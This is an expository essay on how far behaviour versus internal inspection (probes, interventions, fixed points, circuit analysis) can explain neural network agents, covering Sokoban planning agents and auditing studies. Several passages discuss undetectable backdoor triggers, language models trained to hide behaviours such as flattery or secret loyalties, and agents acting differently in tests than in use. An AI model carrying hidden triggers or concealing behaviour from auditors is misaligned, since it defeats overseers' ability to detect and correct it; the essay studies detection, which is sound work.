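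Moore also showed that for every experiment on a machine, there is another machine that would have given the same results but that some further experiment could distinguish from the first. For example, a robot might turn round at every second bump until the millionth and then stop doing so. But he showed that if the experimenter knows that two machines have at most n states each, a sequence of fewer than 2n inputs is enough to reveal any difference between them. Nobody has a useful limit of this kind for a large neural network.

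### The hidden part of a linear system

In the early 1960s, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman proved a similar result for linear systems. A linear controller with memory has the form

m(t+1) = A·m(t) + B·y(t)

u(t) = C·m(t)

where m is a list of stored values and A, B and C are matrices of weights. If the memory starts at zero, the push is a weighted sum of past readings, and the weights are the products CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. Two controllers for which these products are equal have the same input-output law, even if their matrices differ.

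Kalman showed that input-output data determine only the part of the memory that is both *controllable* (inputs can change it) and *observable* (it affects the output). Suppose the pole's controller stores an extra value that grows by 10 per cent at each step and also adds in each new reading. If the push doesn't depend on this value, it can't be detected from any log or query. But after one reading of 1 degree followed by readings of zero, the value will exceed the maximum for the common 32-bit format within about 930 steps. If the software then crashes, the controller will fail with no earlier sign in its behaviour.

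Input-output data determine even the controllable and observable part only up to a change of coordinates. A controller with A = 0.5, B = 1 and C = −0.8 behaves exactly like one with A = 0.5, B = 10 and C = −0.08. The second stores numbers ten times as large and gives them a tenth of the weight. A controller with several stored values could also store their sums and differences instead and behave the same way. Rotating the internal activity of a linear recurrent network, or rescaling its input and output weights in opposite directions, leaves its behaviour unchanged, and Qian and Pehlevan (2026) use both facts to simplify their analysis in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*.

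As with Moore's machines, a finite test is enough if the size of the memory is limited. If a controller has at most n stored values, the first 2n products determine all the others. With one stored value, an explainer can feed in a single reading of 1 and record pushes of −0.8 and −0.4 at the next two steps. The second push is half the first, so each later push will be half the one before.

### A loop and a chain

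In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks that give the same output after two steps but are wired very differently. They compared the insides of the networks using φ, a measure from integrated information theory, because behaviour doesn't determine φ and they could calculate it exactly in small networks. The theory, which is controversial, identifies φ with consciousness, but He and colleagues take no position on the theory.

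Roughly, φ is how much of a system's power to constrain its own previous and next states would be lost under the least damaging way of cutting it into parts. The calculation starts by finding the previous state and the next state that the current state constrains most strongly. For each possible cut C, it then finds the loss L(C) in bits and the number of severed connections e(C). A system with four units has 150 possible cuts. The cut C* with the smallest loss per connection, L(C)/e(C), determines the result:

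φ = the smaller of L(C*) and I

where I is a cap based on how strongly the current state constrains the other two.

In a chain where each unit receives input only from the one before it, nothing feeds into the first unit. Cutting the connections into that unit therefore changes nothing, and φ is zero. A network with loops can have a positive φ.

Each network has four units that are either on or off. The input is the starting state of unit 1. The output is the state two steps later of unit 1 in the looped network, or of unit 3 in the chain.

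| | Network with loops | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| What each unit reads | The other three units | The unit before it |
| What it computes | Whether an odd number of them are on | A copy |
| How often it is right | 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% | 69.7%, except for the first unit, which switches at random |
| How often the output matches the input | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| φ | 0.28 bits | 0 |

The looped network copies its input over two steps because any state that enters the calculation an even number of times cancels out. The starting state of each of the other three units enters twice and the input enters three times, so only the input survives. Noise in the four units reduces the match between input and output to 57.8 per cent, and He and colleagues chose the chain's reliability to give the same figure. Someone who sets the input and reads only this output gets no evidence about which network is inside,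 however many trials they run.

Recording the interior units quickly distinguishes the chain from the looped network. After one step, unit 2 of the chain depends only on the input, but unit 2 of the looped network depends on all three other units. If the looped network is the real one and the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in its favour after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

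These small numbers apply only when choosing between two known candidates. Ruling out every mechanism that would make a claim about φ false can take far more data. For a similar network with a larger φ, He and colleagues needed a median of about 39,000 recorded transitions to establish that φ was above 1.004 bits, even with a test designed for that claim.

The two networks are also not strictly functionally equivalent, because their outputs match only at a delay of two steps. After one step, the probability of being on can differ by as much as 0.48 between unit 1 of the looped network and unit 2 of the chain. After three steps, with unit 4 of the chain as the output, the largest difference is 0.07. An experimenter who can choose when to read the output could therefore distinguish the networks without looking inside.

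He and colleagues also prove more generally that for every network of n units of this kind and any number of steps T, there is a feed-forward network of n(T + 1) units with φ = 0 whose last layer has the same probabilities as the original after T steps. For a four-unit network that runs for 1,000 steps, the feed-forward equivalent has 4,004 units. The equivalent can be very large, but because it exists, the final output alone can't establish that a system contains loops.

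### How much evidence a claim needs

He and colleagues describe these limits with a single quantity, D*. For a claim such as "φ is above zero", D* is the average information per trial that separates the real system from the most similar system for which the claim is false, if the experimenter uses the best available mix of tests. Where D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that is certain to confirm it eventually needs on average at least

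ln(1/α)/D*

trials, where α is the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim when it is false. With α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3, so a D* of 0.001 means at least 3,000 trials on average.

D* depends on what the experimenter can record and change. With access to an interior unit, the information that separates the two small networks rises from zero to about 0.18 per trial. But in a version of the looped network where one unit goes unrecorded, systems whose φ differs by up to 1.13 bits produce the same one-step data. Since φ can't exceed 1.21 bits in a system of four units, these data barely constrain it. Recording later steps or changing the hidden unit directly can help.

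An accurate surrogate doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. He and colleagues fitted surrogate networks to about 260,000 transitions, including the internal units. The surrogates predicted the transitions almost perfectly, but 1 per cent of them gave a φ wrong by more than 20 per cent, because φ can jump when a tiny change in the network makes a different cut the least damaging. A measure that varied smoothly would be less vulnerable, but anyone who infers a mechanism from a surrogate should still check how much the inferred mechanism changes between surrogates that fit about equally well.

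### Networks that learn the same task differently

Networks that learn the same task usually behave alike only under the conditions covered in training. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 two-neuron networks to start with the first neuron active and have the second active instead at time 10. After reaching this target, some networks settled near it, some kept circling near it, and some passed through it before their activity faded. An observer who looked only at time 10 could not tell them apart.

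Turner and colleagues then trained 400 larger networks, with 20 to 50 hidden units, on each of three harder tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses, "ready" and "set", and must then wait as long as the gap between them before responding. The training gaps ranged from 20 to 50 steps.

Two of these networks solve the task in very different ways. One follows separate paths through its internal states before and after the "set" pulse, and its activity while it waits for the pulse is nearly circular. The other uses a single countdown. "Ready" starts it, "set" moves it back to an earlier point, and the network responds when the countdown runs out. Both networks perform well on the training gaps, but if "set" comes too late, the countdown network responds before receiving it.

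Behavioural tests outside the training range revealed many such differences without access to the networks' internals. For each task, Turner and colleagues could sort the 400 networks into a handful of types. In another task that also involved comparing time intervals, internal activity was less clearly related to unusual behaviour. Some networks that behave alike even in harder tests may work differently internally.

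Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. They measured variation in behaviour, internal dynamics and weights separately, because networks that perform equally well can have very different solutions. Someone who studies one trained network in detail therefore can't assume that the next one works the same way, even if it scores the same.

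Networks can learn the same task but use their neurons differently. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four frequency bands when they received a short pulse. All 20 learned the task. Some used largely the same neurons for the two fastest rhythms, while others used more separate groups. The correlation between how strongly each neuron took part in one of these two rhythms and in the other ranged from 0.46 to 0.92 across the networks.

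Yamaguti and Nakamura also held some neurons at their average activity to see which ones mattered. Holding the fastest 10 per cent reduced the power of both fast rhythms to almost nothing in the typical network. Holding the slowest 10 per cent left a median of 96 per cent of the fastest rhythm's power. The role of the fast neurons was consistent, although the networks differed in how they divided the task among their neurons. Training scored only how much of the output's power fell in the right band, so these networks are not functionally equivalent, and their exact outputs may differ. But recordings of the output alone could not have shown which neurons each network depended on.

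The training method can also make a task's solutions look less varied than they are. Qian and Pehlevan study networks that receive a number and must output it after a delay, but may output anything at other times. One solution holds the number steadily in a single pattern of activity. Another amplifies it while passing it along a chain of patterns, so that it reaches the output at the right moment and then fades. Gradient-based training from small initial weights finds the steady solution, which needs only small weights. The chain solution needs larger weights but much less activity, and it is more sensitive to noise.

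*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find alternative mechanisms by penalising each new network if its activity resembles that of earlier networks. The resulting networks keep information in changing patterns of activity instead of steady ones, and sometimes do better in difficult conditions outside the training range. Even if 20 ordinary training runs produce the same mechanism, an agent trained in another way may use a different one.

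Turner and colleagues cite an earlier study of thousands of networks that concluded the underlying computation was largely the same across architectures, even though the geometry of the activity varied. They attribute the disagreement with their own results to the choice of tasks and to their use of unexpected inputs.

### Which new test to try

Better tests can reveal a difference between two systems only if they happen to act on it. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, discuss two nerve circuits from crabs that behave alike under normal conditions and under one disturbance, but differently under another. An experimenter who tried only the first disturbance might wrongly conclude that the circuits were interchangeable.

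Paclet and Duprat argue that circuits with different structures must behave differently in some context. They describe this as a biological inference, and it is plausible for nerve cells, which change in many ways with temperature or chemistry. It is not true of controllers in general if "context" means only a change in the inputs. A controller that computes −0.5y and one that computes −0.8y + 0.3y give the same output for every value of y, and they behave differently only when someone changes their internal parts.

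Networks that give the same outputs for every possible input may not share a mechanism either. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report after each digit of a six-digit binary sequence whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 were correct on all 64 possible sequences. To find which units carried the answer, the researchers replaced some units' activations partway through a sequence with those from a different sequence, then checked whether the output changed to match.

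In ten networks, two units were enough to change the output correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Nineteen networks needed three units, and one needed four. These counts depend on the 90 per cent threshold, so a network that needs three units may differ only slightly from one that needs two. Still, perfect accuracy on every sequence of the training length did not determine how many units carried the answer.

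### Differences that are too expensive to find

A short test may exist but be hard to find. For example, someone who knows the code to a six-digit combination lock can distinguish it from a broken lock that never opens with only six key presses. Someone who doesn't know the code may have to try all million codes, and 1,000 failures rule out only 0.1 per cent of them. This doesn't contradict Moore's limit of fewer than 2n inputs, which applies to the length of a suitable test rather than the difficulty of finding it.

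The number of tests needed to search for a trigger grows exponentially with the trigger's length. If an agent can receive ten different readings at each step and misbehaves only after one particular sequence of 12 readings, there are a trillion sequences to try. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 32 years. An agent with a camera can receive far more than ten different readings at each step.

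Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trained model can contain triggered behaviour that no feasible amount of querying will detect. This rules out a general testing procedure that would find every trigger with a feasible number of queries. It doesn't mean that most agents have hidden triggers. Queries can still find some triggers, for instance when a trigger is common or when similar inputs cause part of the unwanted behaviour.

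The two controllers for the pole are exactly equivalent, so they respond identically to every input. A lock and its broken copy differ on at least one input, and that difference could affect someone who uses the lock normally. A rare trigger therefore matters more than an exact equivalence for predicting an agent's actions, but either can matter for predicting what happens after damage or further training.

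### When behaviour does determine the weights

However, Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag proved in *For neural networks, function determines form* (1993) that, for a broad class of recurrent networks, the input-output law fixes the weights almost completely. Two networks in this class with the same law have the same number of units and the same weights, except that the units may be numbered differently and some units may have the signs of all their incoming and outgoing weights reversed.

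The bend in a nonlinear unit makes this possible. In a linear controller, −2 × 0.4y and −4 × 0.2y are the same push. But if the signal passes through the S-shaped function tanh before the final multiplication, the two differ:

| Lean | −2·tanh(0.4y) | −4·tanh(0.2y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | −0.080 | −0.080 |
| 5 degrees | −1.93 | −3.05 |

Near upright, the functions are almost the same, so the explainer needs data from larger leans to tell them apart. Even that data can't show whether both signs have been reversed, because 2·tanh(−0.4y) equals −2·tanh(0.4y) for every y.

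The theorem assumes that the network belongs to the class, with hidden units that use a suitable known function such as tanh. The network must also have no redundant units, and its weights must avoid certain coincidences. For example, two units with the same input weights could be replaced by one without changing the behaviour. Our second controller, with its two linear paths, is another exception. The theorem also assumes that the explainer knows the complete input-output law, whereas real data are finite and noisy.

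Researchers have recovered the weights of some real networks by querying them. The best-known methods work on networks of rectified linear units, which output zero below a threshold and increase in a straight line above it. The network's output has a kink wherever a unit switches on, so an experimenter can locate the kinks and calculate the weights from them. For a single unit with the output −2·max(0, 0.4y − 1), queries reveal a kink at 2.5 degrees and a slope of −0.8 beyond it. Queries can't distinguish this unit from −4·max(0, 0.2y − 0.5), because the two give the same output for every y.

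In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used about three million queries to recover a network with 100,000 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. Their copy matched the original closely on every input. They knew the network's architecture, could choose any input and received precise numerical outputs. Many control agents give much less access. If an agent returns only "left" or "right", adds random noise to its actions or remembers past inputs, it is much harder to locate the points where its output changes slope abruptly.

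These results depend on an added assumption about how the agent works and use behaviour to fill in the rest, so they are consistent with the limit on model-agnostic explanations. If the assumption is wrong, the method may still return a network with the right behaviour, but its weights won't describe how the agent works. For example, an engineer could build a lookup table that copies a small network on every input a sensor can produce. Queries to the table would then recover the network's weights, even though the table has no weights.

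An outsider who recovers the weights also still has most of the explaining to do, because they have only what the developer already had. Someone with all the weights can simulate any internal change and see its effect, but a list of 100,000 numbers doesn't show which changes are worth trying. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 small, an early language model, in 2019. The model has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. To find which heads carried the answer in one simple task, He and colleagues still had to test thousands of combinations on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They found three heads that together were enough to change the answer about 90 per cent of the time.

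## What examining the network adds, and what it costs

Researchers most commonly use probes and internal interventions to find out which parts of a network matter for a behaviour. For recurrent networks, they can also look for states in which the internal activity stops changing.

### Probes and interventions

A *linear probe* tests whether a weighted sum of a network's activations can indicate a given property, such as an obstacle being on the left. The explainer runs the agent, records the activations h at each step, and labels each step by whether the property holds. They then fit weights w so that w·h is high when the property holds and low when it doesn't, and test the probe on new runs.

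A probe's high score means little on its own, because the same information may be easy to read from the input. One of the pole controllers first computes 1.2x, the lean the pole would reach if left alone, and then pushes with 0.5x − 1.2x. A probe could read the predicted lean perfectly from this controller, but also from the raw sensor reading, since 1.2x is a multiple of x. For the same reason, a probe could read it from the controller that simply multiplies x by −0.7 and never computes the prediction. Probing studies therefore need a baseline probe that receives the agent's input instead of its activations.

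An *internal intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. The explainer can set an activation to zero or to its average, replace it with the value from another run, or add the vector w from a probe. At a lean of 10 degrees, the predicting controller's internal value is 12 and its push is −7. Raising that value to 13 changes the push to −8, as it should if the value is a prediction that the controller acts on.

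Probes can also find information that has no effect on behaviour. The controller described earlier is an extreme case, because it stores a growing value that it does not use to compute its push. A probe would read this value without error, but changing the value would not affect any push until the number became too large for the software.

### Finding where a recurrent network comes to rest

David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced the standard form of fixed-point analysis in 2013. Suppose a recurrent network updates its internal state by h(t+1) = F(h(t)) while its input stays constant. A *fixed point* is a state that the update leaves unchanged. To find such states, the explainer starts from internal states recorded in real runs and uses gradients to reduce

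q(h) = ½·|F(h) − h|²

A state is a fixed point if q is zero there. If q is small but not zero, the state changes slowly, which can also matter for behaviour. The explainer then approximates F near each of these points with a linear system, which shows whether small deviations from the point grow or shrink.

A single unit with m(t+1) = tanh(2m(t) + i(t)), where i is its input, illustrates what examining the network can reveal. With no input, the unit has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. A small deviation from 0 doubles at each step, while a small deviation from either of the others shrinks to about 17 per cent of its size. The unit therefore stores the sign of the last strong pulse while undisturbed. The equation can also be used to predict how strong a pulse must be to change the stored sign. From 0.96, a pulse of −1.8 has no lasting effect, while a pulse of −2 flips the unit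 to −0.96.

Behavioural tests could show that the memory lasts for 200 steps or 2,000, but only the update rule shows that it has no time limit. However, the method is limited for control agents because it holds the input constant. In a closed loop, the agent's actions change its input, so a resting state of the network may not be a resting state of the loop, and a walking robot may never come to rest.

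### An agent that seemed to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network trained to play the game by model-free reinforcement learning. The network had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, but it behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved more levels when it had to stand still for the first few steps, which gave it extra computing time.

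Learned heuristics could also have produced this behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the network inside a DRC agent to find out whether it plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their agent solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen in training.

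The network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board. Bush and colleagues guessed that a square's numbers would encode the direction in which the agent will next move onto that square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each answer can be up, down, left, right or never. They trained probes to predict these answers from the numbers, using 3,000 episodes and taking the correct answers from what the agent went on to do, and tested them on another 1,000. The baseline probes received the board itself instead of the network's numbers.

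The table gives macro F1 scores, which measure how well a probe identifies each of the five answers, averaged equally across the five. A perfect probe scores 1. Accuracy would be misleading because a probe could be right about box pushes for roughly nine squares in ten by always answering "never".

| What the probe predicts, and from what | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
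| Agent's moves, from one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Box pushes, from one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Agent's moves, from a 3-by-3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes, from a 3-by-3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Including the surrounding squares helps the baseline probes much more than it helps the others, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square mostly at that square. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes for these actions did only slightly better than their baseline, although they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. The network therefore seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares rather than as a list of moves.

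When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded arrows became better predictions of what it later did. They also built levels where a box and its target lie at the far end of a corridor, and the entrance square is a target with another box beside it. Pushing that second box onto the entrance target blocks the corridor for good. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. A search that spreads back from the far end would produce this pattern. Someone without access to the network's internals could also have run the corridor test, since it needs only control of the environment.

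### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then changed the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would change to match. They used levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. At each square of the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

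| Success rate in 200 levels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's route, so some of them must have worked quite often. Disturbing the activations along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. Random vectors almost never worked for the box's route in layer 3, so the result there is more convincing than the higher success rates for the agent's route.

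Interventions could also help the agent. It solved none of another 200 corridor levels without waiting, but when the researchers added the right arrows to its plan, it solved some of them immediately, so the edit partly replaced the extra computing time. The arrows became readable during the same period of training when the agent began to benefit from waiting.

This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it *evaluates* them is weaker, because it comes mainly from selected examples in which the decoded plan leads to a dead end and then changes. In some levels where the researchers removed a wall partway through, the plan didn't change to the new, shorter route.

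### From the plan to the algorithm

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how another DRC network builds its plans. They inspected all 96 of its channels, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square. In 59 of them, high values mark the squares where the agent or a box will move in certain directions. Erasing the memory of these 59 channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't explain the difference.

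The weights between these channels act as rules for extending a path. The network marks short path segments next to boxes and targets, then extends them by a few squares in each round of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. This shows how the network discards a bad plan, a part of the argument that had rested on selected examples.

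Taufeeque and colleagues also used the mechanism to change the agent's behaviour in ways that would be hard to discover from its behaviour alone. They had trained the network only on 10-by-10 boards, but strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. They also found that the path activations don't represent a route's length. The agent normally takes the shorter route because shorter paths tend to connect first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Someone who inferred a cost function from the agent's usual behaviour would probably conclude that it compares route lengths, and would not expect this exception.

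The researchers conclude that probes find representations that predict behaviour but don't cause it, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their figures support this only in part. Editing the agent-movement channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for a probe. For box movements the figures were 86 and 82 per cent, a small difference given the margins of error. The explanation is incomplete, since they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They analysed one network in detail and found the same main components in four others trained from different random seeds.

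### Moving a goal

In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues edited an agent's apparent goal. The agent had learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels in its network that tracked the cheese's location, and by editing them they could partly control where the agent went.

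The same approach could help with the coin game described earlier. If some of the agent's channels still track a moved coin as the agent runs past, failure to recognise the coin is a less likely reason for running past it.

### Comparing the two kinds of access

None of these studies tested whether someone without access to the network could have predicted the agents equally well with as much work. Researchers have made that comparison with language models. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then give an investigator different tools and test which help to find it.

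In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. Another language model investigated each model and could make ten guesses at the end. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools raised the success rate to between 52 and 58 per cent without needing access to activations. They used a third language model to write many varied prompts, such as text fragments for the target model to continue.

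Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which adds a vector meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

The tools in this comparison differed in more than their access to the network. The same black-box techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to write each prompt itself, so much of the gain came from trying more inputs. Three of the internal tools read activations from just 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the investigator overlooked or misread. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*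 (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ranking for models that keep a secret, such as a word or the user's gender. Internal methods helped, but making the model continue a sentence like "My secret is" worked better.

### When the model won't explain itself

A language model can sometimes state the rule it follows, which makes black-box methods look effective. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this, using 720 small language models trained to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. Each case had ten labelled fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the tree used between one and four of them. Some models learned to give true reasons for their answers, some false ones, and some had no training in giving reasons.

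An investigator saw a model's answers to ten random cases and had to predict its answers to others. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much an internal reading can improve the best possible predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the average information, in nats, that the reading adds about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what its earlier answers and stated reasons provide. If I is 0.005, accuracy can rise by at most 5 percentage points. If I is zero, an apparent gain from an internal tool must come from something else, such as better use of those earlier answers.

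The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of error of about two points:

| Information added to the ten answers | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients for each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
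| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the reasons were true, using them worked best. Otherwise, relevance patching worked best, scoring 4 to 5 points higher than the answers alone. With three answers instead of ten, its lead grew to about 10 points in the models that gave false reasons or had not been trained to give reasons. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing didn't reliably help. Zhong and colleagues looked into why and found that the gradient scores mainly reflected whether a field affected the decision, while most of the other readings mainly reflected which field it was.

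However, a simple program that looked for decision trees consistent with the ten answers did nearly as well as relevance patching, without any internal access (last row of the table). The program had an unfair advantage because it assumed the right kind of rule, but here that assumption helped almost as much as access to the system's gradients.

The investigators also couldn't choose which cases to ask about, a limitation Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. A gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, so investigators who could change one field at a time might learn much the same with ten extra queries per case. The experiment shows that gradients can save queries when queries are scarce, but not that they reveal anything about these models that queries couldn't.

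Other comparisons have mixed results. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three internal tools helped an investigator find a planted racial bias, but steering made the investigator worse at finding an age bias, lowering the recovery score by 0.21. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), an internal method often indicated substantial bias where ordinary input-output tests showed little. Altering the inputs in a different way then confirmed the risk, so behavioural data could also reveal the bias, but the internal method did so without anyone having to think of the right inputs.

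### Do these results apply to controllers?

The comparisons above concern language models. Some of the most successful black-box tools, such as asking the model for its reasons or making it finish a sentence, cannot be used on a controller such as one for a walking robot. Among the conditions Zhong and colleagues tested, the closest match to a controller is a model that was not trained to give reasons, and relevance patching helped in that condition.

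Other differences favour black-box methods. In a simulator, an explainer can often run a controller millions of times, choose its inputs and reset it, whereas the investigators in *Pando* saw ten random answers. A controller's inputs may also be few and easy to vary. Gradients may then lose the advantage they had when queries were scarce, except for agents that see camera images or depend on long histories.

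The hidden behaviours in these studies were also planted by further training on narrow examples, and some kinds of planted behaviour are easier to find from inside than others. A fault that develops during ordinary reinforcement learning may leave different traces. The investigators only had to discover or predict behaviour, so the comparisons don't test whether black-box methods can explain how a system computes its actions. In general they can't, because functionally equivalent systems can compute the same actions in different ways. The comparisons do give someone who wants to predict a controller's actions a good reason to try more varied queries before studying the weights. They don't weaken the Sokoban results, which answer a different question.

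### The explainer supplies the concepts

A probe can only find what researchers thought to look for. Bush and colleagues had to guess that the agent would represent its plan square by square, and in a form that a weighted sum can read. They warn that the square-by-square assumption probably fails for simulated robots with ordinary fully connected networks, which have no map-like layout. If a probe fails, the network may lack the information or store it in a form the probe can't read. A more complex probe could read more forms, but it might also learn to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

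Interventions have a related weakness. Bush and colleagues found that adding the probe vectors too strongly made their interventions less successful, probably because it moved the activations outside their normal range. As with impossible inputs, we may learn little about how a network usually works from its response to activations that never occur in normal use.

Internal explanations can also go out of date. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every saved version of the agent, because the labels depend on the agent's behaviour, which changes during training. The mechanism may also change while performance stays the same. In a study by He and colleagues of the second half of a language model's training, the smallest set of attention heads able to carry an answer grew from two to three and then shrank back to two, while accuracy barely changed. Any developer who updates an agent would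 have to repeat at least the main internal tests.

Examining the network also takes a lot of work. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand in a network that is small by current standards. Automation may reduce this work, but it doesn't guarantee better tools. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try 78 ways of improving their investigator, which took about 25 hours and cost about $600. The best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching.

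### Several mechanisms for one network

Even when every weight in a network is known, there may be no single correct explanation of its behaviour. Suppose two units in a robot's network each switch on when there is an obstacle ahead, and the robot brakes if either is on. One researcher switches on unit 1, sees the robot brake, and concludes that unit 1 is the obstacle detector. Another does the same with unit 2 and concludes that unit 2 is the detector. A third switches off the units one at a time near an obstacle, sees the robot brake both times, and concludes that neither unit matters.

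Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this problem is widespread even in very small networks trained on simple logical functions. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have many interpretations that passed the usual causal tests. Some of these explanations were incompatible. A researcher who stops at the first explanation that passes may therefore report only one of many candidate mechanisms.

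More interventions can help, as when switching off both of the robot's units at once would show that they back each other up. But when explanations differ only in how they group or name the same operations, further experiments may not distinguish between them. The explainer then has to choose by some other standard, such as simplicity or usefulness, and should say so.

Another reply is to make more modest claims. "Some set of at most two units is enough to change the answer" can be true even if several different pairs would do, so rival circuits don't refute it. He and colleagues tested claims of this kind, along with one about how a model refuses requests, in seven language models. They stated each claim in advance and predicted how many interventions they would need to test it. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims about circuits, and for 89 per cent of these the number of interventions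 fell within the predicted range. Claims that are only narrowly true need more interventions. If a set of units has to change the answer in 90 per cent of trials, confirming this for a set that succeeds 92 per cent of the time takes roughly four times as many trials as for one that succeeds 94 per cent of the time.

These confirmed claims give much less than a full account of the algorithm. They are enough to work out where to monitor or edit a network, but not whether it is searching for an answer or looking one up.

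### Is the evidence circular?

Richens and colleagues, who proved the theorem about recovering world models from policies, object to using internal interventions as evidence for such models. They argue that checking whether an agent's behaviour stays consistent with an intervention risks circular reasoning. Roughly, the researcher must first assume what an agent with an altered model would do. If the agent does it, the researcher counts this as evidence for a model, although the prediction already assumed that the agent acts on one.

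This objection is fair against a study that tries one interpretation and reports that it fits, but the Sokoban studies are less open to it. The idea that the network stores a list of future actions did badly in the same kind of test, so the method can reject an interpretation. The studies also use random vectors as a comparison that doesn't assume a plan. The change that let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level is hard to dismiss as circular too, because it worked regardless of whether the activations are called a plan.

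Part of the disagreement is about definitions. To count an agent as planning, Bush and colleagues require it to predict the consequences of its actions somehow, but not to have a separate model of its environment. Someone with a stricter definition could accept all their measurements and still deny that the agent plans, but would have no reason to expect it to behave differently.

### Deciding whether to open the network

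An explainer can usually decide by writing down the explanations that still fit and asking where their predictions differ:

| Finding from outside | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Two explanations predict different actions in a situation that the explainer can create | Create the situation and leave the network closed |
| The explanations predict the same actions, but different effects of damage, editing or further training | Open the network, because this is a question about its parts |
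| The agent does better with extra computing time | Vary the time and the difficulty first, then open the network if it matters what the agent plans before it moves |
| Failures occur in scattered states with no visible pattern in the inputs | Open the network to look for a shared internal cause, then test that cause in new runs |
| The agent behaves differently in tests and in real use | Open the network if disguised tests can't show why |
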